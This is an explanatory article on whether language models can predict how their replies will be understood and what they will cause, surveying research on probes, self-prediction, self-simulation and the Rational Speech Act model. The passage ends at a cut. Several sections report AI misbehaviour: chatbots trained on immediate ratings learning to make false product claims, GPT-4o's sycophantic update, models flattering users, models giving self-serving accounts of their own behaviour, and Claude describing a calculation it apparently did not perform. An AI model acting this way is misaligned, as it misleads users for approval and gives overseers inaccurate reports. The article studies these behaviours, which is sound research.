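# What a language model would need in order to predict how its words will be understood and what they will cause

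## What it means for a model to predict the effects of its words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People ask these assistants about their health, money and marriages, and the answers sometimes change what they do. Before sending a reply, an assistant could in principle predict how the person reading it (the recipient) will understand it, how they will feel, what they will do, and what will follow for others. A prediction of what a particular reply would cause is an effect forecast. Chess programs have made comparable forecasts for decades by trying out moves and the likely responses to them. It is harder to establish whether a language model does anything similar, because it can write a reply without forecasting the effects.

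### How a model writes

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the lengthened text. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. If $c$ stands for the conversation so far and $r$ for a reply consisting of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

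$$P(r \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Every factor concerns only the next piece of text, not the person who will read it. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that take images as well as text, describes generation as a "linguistic phase" in which each step only lengthens the text. It adds a "causal phase", a function $\Phi$ that maps the finished reply to its physical or social consequence. A model can complete the linguistic phase without computing anything like $\Phi$.

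A language model might learn to predict the effects of its words in either main stage of training, but neither stage requires it to. In pretraining, the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Novels and forum threads are full of people reacting to one another, so some knowledge of reactions is useful, but only for predicting text. Developers then adjust the model so that its replies score higher with human raters or with programs that stand in for them.

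Generating one token per pass restricts a model's output, but it doesn't rule out a forecast, because the network may compute a great deal before producing each token. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of systems that model their surroundings, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify token-by-token generation as one-step prediction. They reserve "simulator" for a system that plays out the consequences of several courses of action before choosing one, but they allow that a single system may do either, depending on the task.

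### From a reply to its consequences

Suppose a user writes, "I've decided to quit my job and live off my paintings. Thoughts?" One candidate reply (one the model could send but hasn't yet) is "That's a brave decision." Another is a question about how many months of expenses the user has saved.

"That's a brave decision" can affect the world only through the user, who first has to interpret it, perhaps as an endorsement or as a tactful way of calling the plan reckless. The user feels relieved in the first case and stung in the second. The interpretation and the feeling both influence what the user does, such as handing in notice on Monday or waiting a while, and that action then affects other people, such as a partner who shares the rent. The question about savings starts a different sequence of effects. The user may hear practical interest or veiled doubt, may feel taken seriously or deflated,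 and may look at a bank statement before writing a resignation letter.

The chain thus has five steps: candidate reply, interpretation, feeling, action, wider effect. Since nobody knows in advance which interpretation or action will occur, a forecast has to cover the possibilities and weight each by its probability. The expected value of a reply is then

$$EV(r) = \sum_{i}\sum_{f}\sum_{a}\sum_{w} P(i \mid r, c)\, P(f \mid i, c)\, P(a \mid i, f, c)\, P(w \mid a, c)\, V(i, f, a, w)$$

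where

- $r$ is the candidate reply, and $c$ is the context: the conversation so far and whatever else the model has to go on about the recipient;
- $i$ is an interpretation, and $P(i \mid r, c)$ is the probability that the recipient reads $r$ in that way;
- $f$ is a feeling, with its probability given the interpretation;
- $a$ is an action, with its probability given both the interpretation and the feeling, because people act on what they have understood as well as on their mood;
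- $w$ is a wider effect, with its probability given the action;
- $V$ is the value of the whole course of events. It depends on all four steps, since a false belief or a needless hurt counts for something even if no action follows.

The four summation signs mean adding up the results for every combination of reading, feeling, action and wider effect. In an invented example, one path might have a probability of 0.6 that the user hears "brave" as an endorsement, 0.5 that the endorsement brings relief, 0.4 that the relieved user resigns within the week, and 0.3 that the resignation leaves the household short of rent by spring. The product is 0.036, so the path contributes 0.036 times the value of that ending, which is negative. With three readings, four feelings, five actions and ten wider effects, each candidate reply has 600 such paths, which is why simulation takes substantial computation.

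The wording of the reply appears only in the factor $P(i \mid r, c)$. If tone counts as part of the interpretation, the wording can affect what happens only through that factor. A model that puts the chance of resignation at 80 percent whichever reply it considers is making a forecast about the user without predicting the effect of its own words. Chu and colleagues call a system a simulator only if it has intervention sensitivity, meaning that a change in the action produces a stable change in the predicted future, in a sensible direction. They point out that a simulated future can be coherent without depending on the action that supposedly caused it.

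Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a study of how to train chatbots that give advice, formalise much of the same route. In their account the conversation leaves the user in an internal state $z$, which covers both interpretation and feeling. The state $z$ determines how probable each action is, the action changes the state of the world $s$, and the user's utility is the sum of the rewards collected along the way:

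$$U = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward at time $t$ (no longer the reply), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The rewards also depend on the user's preferences, which are initially unknown to the chatbot. The five-step chain describes a single pass, while this version lets the user act, see what happens, revise $z$ and act again over time. For example, a painter who has sold nothing by March may return to office work by April.

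### Forecasting the reply and forecasting its effects

Before replying, a model could predict both what it will say and what would happen if it said it, so the two predictions are easy to confuse. A self-prediction is correct if the model then writes what it predicted, whereas an effect forecast is correct only if the recipient and the world behave as predicted. A program that answered every message with "That's a brave decision" could predict its own replies perfectly without containing any information about how the sentence affects people.

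Some of the clearest evidence that models look ahead concerns their own words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The initial hypothesis was that the model would write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. Instead, the network already contained a representation of "rabbit" before the second line began. Subtracting that representation led the model to write a line ending in "habit", and inserting "green" led it to write a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The network was working towards a word in its own text, and the experiment did not address how a reader would take the poem.

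How far ahead such plans reach seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined this in models trained for the study. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token mostly carried information about the next few tokens. On a task that required a path between two fixed points, it also carried a relatively large amount of information about later tokens.

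An effect forecast has one practical advantage over a self-prediction, because the reply can already exist when the forecast is made. A model can write a draft, and then the same model or a different one can read it and estimate what it would cause. Experiments on self-prediction become relevant when the forecast extends past the current reply, since it then has to account for the model's own next turn. The forecast also becomes circular once the model uses it to choose its reply.

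However, judging a draft and writing a good one are separate skills. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared the two skills item by item on a logical deduction task. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, were more likely to produce a valid conclusion on items they judged correctly. Most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less likely to do so. Deduction is quite different from predicting a reader's reaction, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that can spot false encouragement in someone else's draft will keep it out of its own.

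### Simulation, silent representation and habit

If the model does ask about savings, the question alone does not show whether the model made a forecast before asking. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, compares the problem to watching an agent at a junction. The agent may turn left because it weighed both paths, because it has a stored response to a familiar sight, or because it follows a simple local rule, and the observer sees the same turn in each case. A language model's forecast could likewise be an explicit simulation, an internal representation that it never writes out, or a habit left by training on past outcomes.

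In an explicit simulation, the system generates candidate replies, predicts what each would lead to, and uses those predictions to choose one. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) gives a small example that predicts only how words will be interpreted. The system has to give a clue for a position on a scale. It considers 32 possible clues and weights each by the probability that a speaker would offer it and the probability that a listener model would infer the right position from it. The listener model is a component that estimates which meaning a recipient will take from given words.

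A simulation of this sort leaves a written record of candidate replies and predicted reactions, but that record does not prove that the written steps produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude, asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, though they could find no internal trace of it. A better test is to change the predicted reaction in the record from "resigns on Monday" to "laughs it off", leave everything else alone, and check whether the system now picks a different reply.

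Researchers need two kinds of evidence to identify a representation that stays inside the network. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes encoding evidence, which shows what information is present, from causal evidence, which shows what information the model uses. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) combines them in a definition. A model plans for a later word if an internal component at an earlier position encodes that word, and if subtracting the component changes what the model writes next. The definition would also work for predictions of effects if "a later word" were replaced with "the recipient's reaction".

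The nearest thing to such a case comes from *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own models. It describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can use without writing the word. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model activates the pattern for "spider" and answers 8. When the researchers swapped that pattern for the one for "ant", it answered 6. In another example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently unaware of the danger, and the patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" become active while the model is still reading the message. In the version that had only been pretrained, they became active only once the reply had started. The model is silently assessing consequences before it replies, but they are consequences of what the user has already done, and a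 pattern for "dangerous" is not a prediction of how the user would respond to a particular wording.

Sion's own experiment shows how easily this kind of search can mislead. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, had to choose between two branches of a small graph described in text. Sion trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations, to identify a state on the branch the model did not choose. The probe was right on both members of a matched pair of graphs in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 19.5 percent for a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up designed to rule out such shortcuts, the probe's accuracy was 52.1 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the difference is well within chance. Sion draws no conclusion about whether the model simulates the branch it did not choose,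 since the probe may have failed only because it was a weak instrument.

The experiment suggests what a convincing test for the painter would require. A researcher would keep the user's message and the sent reply the same, change a background fact that affects only how the user would take the reply that wasn't sent, and check whether the internal signal changes accordingly. The researcher would then disturb the signal and check whether the choice of reply changes.

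A model acting from habit doesn't need to predict the effects of its words as it writes. Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots, built on the small and now old models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using ratings from a larger model that also played the customer. The larger model rated each conversation either immediately or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought really had the 8K resolution it wanted. With immediate ratings, the chatbots learned to make false claims about the products, and satisfaction rose while the simulated customers' real benefit fell below zero. With delayed ratings, both satisfaction and real benefit rose.

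The researchers then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot on 200 people in a staged shop. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the average for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other stood at 3.71. The regret rates, based on buyers' decisions to return the product, were 0.64 and 0.23 respectively. The forecasting had taken place during training, and neither chatbot simulated anything when it answered. In this arrangement, known as amortisation, the forecasting persisted as a disposition to speak in a certain way.

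Models with bad habits have reached the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model of ChatGPT. It withdrew the update four days later because the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". One would expect such a model to say things like "That's a brave decision". This is the company's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it matches what Liang and colleagues produced on purpose.

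Such a habit need not come from ratings. Psychologists have often treated human habits as learned from reward, in contrast to deliberate planning. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) summarises more recent accounts that tie habits to repetition instead. A model might call the painter brave simply because people in its training text so often say that to friends who resign.

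One can detect a habit by changing the consequences and leaving the familiar cues in place. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does this with seven models. Each model writes the same piece, such as a grant abstract, twice. The two prompts differ only in what will happen if the piece succeeds, such as how many lives it will save in a given country. Judges who cannot see the stakes then compare the two texts. The paper reports a mismatch between which outcomes the models prefer and how well they write. Habit could explain this mismatch, but it would also appear if a model registered the stakes and was already writing as well as it could.

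In the painter example, the equivalent change would be to add that the user has three years of expenses in the bank. A crude habit triggered by the words "quit my job" would still produce the question about savings. But a finer habit, trained on many such conversations, would drop the question just as a forecast would, so behaviour alone cannot always distinguish the two. A further test could use the method from Anthropic's workspace study. When the researchers deleted the most active of the silent patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to nothing. If the model still asked about savings after such a deletion, and asked only those users who needed the question, habit would be the better explanation.

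## Predicting what the model itself will say

Suppose the assistant is about to send "That's a brave decision" and expects the painter to answer, "So I should hand in my notice tomorrow?" Whether the painter then resigns may depend on the assistant's next reply, which could endorse the plan or finally bring up savings. To predict what the painter will do, the assistant therefore has to predict what it will say itself.

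Researchers have tried to predict a model's response by training a probe on the model's activations, prompting it to predict that response, or running it on the imagined conversation.

### Reading the activations

A model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. At each layer, the network turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. A probe uses these to predict something about the answer, such as whether the model will refuse or how many tokens it will write. To build a probe, researchers store the activations from the end of many prompts, let the model answer each prompt, label the answers, and fit the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.

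Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built such probes for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is now old. The model had to explain its reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question, and the probe had to predict the answer from the last token of the prompt. One question asked whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The model's explanation began "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits either answer. The probe predicted the model's answers better than guessing on all eight sets of questions, though its accuracy varied widely between sets.

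An unreliable probe is more useful if it can abstain. Ashok and May used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a confidence threshold on examples held back from training. If $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to its preferred label, the threshold is the lowest value $q$ for which

$$\frac{\text{held-back examples with } p \ge q \text{ and a correct prediction}}{\text{held-back examples with } p \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

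When $p$ falls below $q$ on a new prompt, the system makes no prediction and lets the model answer as usual. When $p$ is high enough, the system can skip the model's answer and save the computation. The method's guarantee depends on new prompts resembling the held-back ones, so it would not hold if someone set the threshold on exam questions and then applied it to conversations about quitting a job.

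How often the probes made a prediction depended on the behaviour. On a collection of harmful and harmless requests, they made a prediction about refusal in 83 percent of cases. On two collections that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, they did so in 44 and 15 percent. More than 90 percent of these predictions were correct. It was harder to predict whether the model would fail to follow a required data format called JSON. On one of three question sets the probes never reached the threshold, and on the others their accuracy was as low as 84 percent, below the target. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking, in which a prompt tricks a model into breaking its rules, by 91 percent.

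The probes did worse when the model wrote more, but the correlation between output length and accuracy was only about −0.06, so the experiment gives little idea of how accuracy would fall over a long conversation. The probes were also close to chance at predicting whether an answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't find knowledge the model lacks.

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for a wider range of properties, mainly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are also small and old. Before the model wrote its first token, probes estimated the length of the reply, the number of reasoning steps, which of four animals would appear in a story, and whether an answer would be correct (the paper's measure of confidence). For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.85, which fell to 0.57 on a different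 collection of prompts. For the version that had only been pretrained, the correlation on the original collection was 0.51, so the later stage of training seems to make length more predictable.

Unlike Ashok and May, Dong and colleagues predicted correctness better than chance. They used nonlinear probes and different questions, and either could explain the difference. Their prediction accuracy was high at the start of the model's reply, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end, when the text so far provided more information.

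A probe that runs during generation can also flag a failure too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. The usual score for such a probe, AUROC, measures how well the probe separates failed replies from healthy ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), but not when it flags them. On the model Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe used, but the share of tokens the probe flagged just before the repetition began was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

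De Negri and colleagues then set each probe's threshold so that at most 5 percent of healthy replies in a validation set raised an alarm. On Apertus and Llama-3.1-8B, the first alarm usually came before the repetition, by a median of 137 to 232 tokens, but on Mistral-7B it usually came afterwards. A probe for false encouragement could also raise its alarm only after the model had written the sentence, and would then score well without preventing the painter from reading it.

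Even an early and accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A prompt that asks for a detailed explanation tends to produce a long reply, so a probe could predict the length from traces of the request, even if the model had not settled on a length. Dong and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions in the language of the question and a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" in advance just by detecting French. They reduced this problem by having models explain before answering, so that the first words would not reveal the choice, but this doesn't remove clues in the prompt itself.

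The probe may also find a real signal that has no influence on the reply. Anthropic's researchers tested for influence by altering the signal for "rabbit", but Dong and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. The evidence that a model plans a rhyme word is therefore stronger than the evidence that it plans the length or content of a whole reply.

### Asking the model

Probes require access to activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* instead trains a simple predictor on the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. The answers serve as measurements, so they can be useful even if they are false.

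A simpler method is to describe a situation to the model, ask what it would do, and use its answer as the prediction. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own replies or name the animal they would write about, the estimates were much less accurate than the probes. Estimates from models that had only been pretrained were near or below chance. Evidently, a model's activations can contain information that the model cannot report.

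Training can improve these reports. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues finetuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict each of the first models. The first models still predicted themselves better, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an equally informed outside model lacks. When they changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

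Models without this finetuning mostly did not show this advantage. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' summary, reports that the finetuned models struggled when the behaviour involved a long output such as a story. They also did no better on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether models have privileged access without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Me, Myself, and π* that they do. In their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, the model must make its prediction without first reasoning in writing. One task gives the model a question and asks for the $k$-th word of the answer it would write. The main text allows $k$ to go up to ten, though the appendix mentions only the first three words. Llama 3.3 70B scored best, with 60.4 percent of words correct, while the much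 larger Hermes 4 405B got 38.2 percent.

Another task presents an ethical dilemma with two options. Naphade and colleagues had the model reason through it ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. They then asked it to predict this average without reasoning, and separately asked for an immediate answer to the dilemma. With GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the average than the immediate answer was, so the model was not just repeating its first reaction.

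Naphade and colleagues also had models predict one another. Across the benchmark, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). A gap at least that large would arise about 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) came to the opposite conclusion. They tested twelve model entries on nine evaluations, counting three leading models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each model predicted how often it would do something under various conditions. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user objected, with exam subjects as the conditions. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model does well if it can tell which subjects make it give in more often.

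The crucial comparison changes whom the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general", and they also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour. The average correlations were:

| What the model sees | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
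|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The 0.35 comes from an average over several models, and averaging removes random errors that a single model's answers still contain. A fairer test compares each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. In that test, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models.

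Blandfort and Pawar also showed models a record of their own past behaviour. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The leading models did not report on themselves detectably better than the smaller ones. On some evaluations, nearly all the reliably measured variation was specific to the model, so the result can't be due simply to all models behaving alike.

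Models consistently gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. Where a high rate was harmful, models shown only a description put their own rate 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they were shown the exact questions, the gap was 0.09. On a test of ability, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. If a developer asks an assistant whether it would start praising the painter's plan under pressure, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

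Finetuning didn't solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved. A finetuned model could therefore accurately describe how it behaved before the training rather than its current behaviour.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models had to predict. A word in one answer, or a choice in one dilemma, depends on a single prompt. When the model reads that prompt, it does some of the computation that would produce the answer, and its prediction can use the result. A rate across many situations depends on how the model would respond to each of them, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents that rate. This explanation fits their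 finetuning results, in which training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

This explanation is incomplete, because models in *Strangers to Themselves* gained almost no advantage over other models even when they saw the exact questions. But they still had to combine their likely answers into a rate, which is different from predicting one answer.

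The controls also differ, because Naphade and colleagues did not ask what an AI agent in general would say. In the dilemma task, the prediction prompt mentions step-by-step reasoning, which might by itself lead the model to give a more considered answer. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, gives some support to this explanation. With the prediction prompt, one layer spread its attention over more of the text, which they suggest produces a broader and more careful analysis. Asking what a careful AI agent would conclude might have the same effect.

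The comparison between models in Introspect-Bench makes that explanation less likely, because general knowledge of AI agents should help every model equally. But the p-value covers the whole benchmark, including a task in which a model guesses a secret word from its own clues, so it does not establish an advantage on word prediction or dilemmas separately. Settling the matter would require testing both kinds of prediction on the same models, with the full set of controls from *Strangers to Themselves*.

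*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a model's report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any prediction an outsider could make with the same or less computation. By that standard, predicting the third word of an answer is weak evidence of introspection, because an outsider could run the model for three words. Predicting the outcome of a long chain of reasoning is a better candidate, because the outsider would have to generate the whole chain.

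Song and colleagues tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

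Other experiments show that some reports do depend on a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, since superseded, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. In another experiment, Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model called the word intentional. It was apparently checking its output against its earlier activations. This check is retrospective, though, and Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail at introspection.

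### Running a copy

A program can predict the model's reply without probes or self-reports by running a copy of the model on the imagined conversation. The copy receives everything the model would have as input at that point and produces an actual reply. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, each run gives only one possible reply, so the program needs several runs to estimate how likely each kind of reply is.

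In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used copies of a model to find out what it would have said if it had not known a particular fact. They tested two models that are now old, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each model 65 scenarios that required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also recorded the model's answers when the text mentioned neither.

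They measured the difference between the informed and uninformed answers in log-odds. For GPT-4.1 the average difference was 3.85, which multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 47. When they asked GPT-4.1 to answer as it would have if it hadn't been told the person's race and gender, the difference rose to 9.24. For Qwen it rose from 1.34 to 5.46. The request reduced some of the average bias between groups, but it moved the individual answers further from those the models gave without the information.

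Adding a version of the scenario without race and gender to the same conversation did not help much either. GPT-4.1's answers still differed by 7.25 on average, presumably because the original text was still in the conversation. A separate copy of the model can be given only the edited scenario, so that it never sees the original. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding.

Both models could call such a copy, but they often didn't. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called a copy in 24 percent of cases, and in a third of those calls it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Some calls included the scenario but not the question. In another test, Christian and Mazor gave the models the answer from a correctly blinded copy. Both models then mostly followed it, and their answers no longer significantly favoured any group.

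The method can also show when a model sides with someone because that person is the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes that gave both sides, and swapped only the labels "my side" and "their side". Both models favoured the user on average. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other party.

Christian and Mazor blinded the copy by replacing the labels with "Person D" and "Person Q". The models followed the copy's verdict more often when it suited the user. GPT-4.1 followed it in 83 percent of cases when it suited the user and 76 percent when it didn't, and Qwen in 94 and 89 percent. Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that the original labels were still in the model's own prompt and kept influencing its final answer.

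In the painter's case, a program could remove "I've decided" and ask a copy of the model what it thinks of someone living off their paintings. If the copy asks about savings and the original does not, the painter's stated decision has affected the reply. To predict the original's next turn, the program should instead leave the conversation intact and add the painter's expected answer. Any error in that expected answer carries over into the prediction.

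Running a model on similar situations is a poor substitute for running it on the actual one. Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour in new scenarios generated to match the descriptions of their tests. The measured rates had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour on the tests themselves. Letting the scenario generator see the real questions did not improve the result. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, on one evaluation of harmful behaviour by AI agents.

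### How human speakers check themselves

Human speakers also seem to check their words before they say them. Naphade and colleagues liken a language model's short-range self-prediction to a forward model in motor control. The brain uses a forward model to predict the sensory result of a movement before making it. In 2013 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that people use forward models for speech as well. On their account, a speaker preparing a word quickly predicts aspects of its meaning, grammar and sound, then compares the prediction with the word as it takes shape. If the two don't match, the speaker can correct the error early, sometimes before anyone hears it.

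Critics have questioned whether speakers could use such a prediction to catch their errors. A simplified prediction may lack the detail needed to find an error, while a fully detailed one would take about as much work as preparing the utterance itself. According to Willem Levelt's older account, which does not use forward models, speakers prepare the words, listen to them as inner speech, and catch errors with the same system they use to understand other people.

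Language models face a similar trade-off. A probe is quick, but it predicts only the property its builders chose, such as the reply's length or whether the model will refuse. Running a copy of the model produces every word but takes as much computation as writing the reply. Having the model reread a draft is closer to Levelt's account, and the model would at least read the word "brave" before the painter does.

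## Predicting how the wording will be understood

"That's a brave decision" literally means that the decision takes courage. The painter may still hear doubt in it, because an assistant that liked the plan could have written "Great idea". Linguists call an inferred meaning like this an implicature. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained implicatures by the conventions people expect each other to follow in conversation, such as being truthful, being relevant, and saying as much as the listener needs. "Some people have noses with two nostrils" is true, but it sounds wrong because the speaker could have said "all".

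Tone matters too, since an answer sounds more reliable when the writer adds a confident aside about how they learned it. Other words are ambiguous, and people use what they know about each other to work out the meaning. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews an experiment in which British listeners linked "bonnet" more often with engine covers when the speaker had a British accent, and with hats when the accent was American. It also describes a 1987 study in which people described postcards of New York to a partner. They used bare place names once they believed the partner was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they believed otherwise.

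To predict how the painter will interpret a reply, a system therefore has to consider what else the speaker could have said and who is reading. Predicting how she will then feel is a separate task.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into probabilities. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every utterance at face value. If $u$ is the utterance and $s$ is what the speaker might want to convey, the literal listener's belief is

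$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of $s$ before the utterance, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the utterance $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so we divide the results by their sum to make them add up to 1.

A pragmatic speaker imagines this listener and prefers utterances that lead the listener to the right $s$:

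$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours the most useful utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker chose the words in this way, and reasons backwards from the words to the meaning:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Wu and Cai describe a game that shows what the last step adds. A red square, a red triangle and a third object are in view, and the speaker may say "red" or "triangle" but not "square". Suppose the third object is neither red nor triangular, all three objects are equally probable, the words take equal effort and $\alpha$ is 1. On hearing "red", the literal listener gives the square and the triangle a probability of 1/2 each. A speaker who means the triangle says "triangle" with probability 2/3 and "red" with probability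 1/3, because "triangle" identifies it for certain. A speaker who means the square can only say "red". The pragmatic listener compares the probability of "red" in each case, 1 for the square and 1/3 for the triangle, and concludes that "red" means the square with probability 3/4. The rise from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from the speaker not saying "triangle", just as the painter's suspicion comes from the absence of "Great idea".

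### Reweighting a language model's replies

Researchers who use the original model have to list the possible utterances and meanings themselves. A language model can supply candidate replies and also play the listener. In the version that *On the Same Wavelength?* uses for producing text, the weight of a candidate is its original probability times the probability that the listener model recovers the intended meaning, divided by the total for all candidates:

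$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) = \frac{P_{S_0}(u \mid s)\; P_{L_0}(s \mid u)}{\sum_{u'} P_{S_0}(u' \mid s)\; P_{L_0}(s \mid u')}$$

$P_{S_0}$ comes from the language model as a speaker and $P_{L_0}$ from the language model as a listener. Suppose that the assistant's reply should convey doubt about the painter's plan. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Candidate reply | Original probability | Probability that the listener hears doubt | Product | New weight |
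|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a brave decision" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.38 |
| "That sounds risky" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.61 |
| "Great idea" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

"Risky" now has a higher weight than "brave", although the model was originally half as likely to write it. The products add up to 0.47, the chance that the painter hears doubt if the system picks a reply using the original probabilities. With the new weights, the chance rises to 0.69, provided the listener model is right about her.

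The speaker in the original model can't say anything false, because a false utterance gives the literal listener no chance of reaching the right conclusion. The language-model version has no such safeguard. "You'll be bankrupt by spring" would convey doubt very well, and the formula would score it highly even if the assistant had no grounds for the claim. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) adds a function that could help. It equals 1 if the norms for that kind of statement permit the utterance and 0 if they don't, so the speaker chooses the most informative of the permitted wordings.

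*On the Same Wavelength?* tested the method on the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue so the listener can guess the number. For a target of 70 on the hot–cold scale, one person gave the clue "early winter", and other people guessed 76.3 on average. The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each and recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, all of which are now old.

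The strongest models came close to human accuracy as listeners, and the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Adding the pragmatic listener's step did not significantly improve the models' accuracy.

Reweighting was more useful when the models wrote the clues. The researchers had Qwen3 32B write clues directly, write them after reasoning step by step, or choose among 32 candidates by the formula. The table shows the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better:

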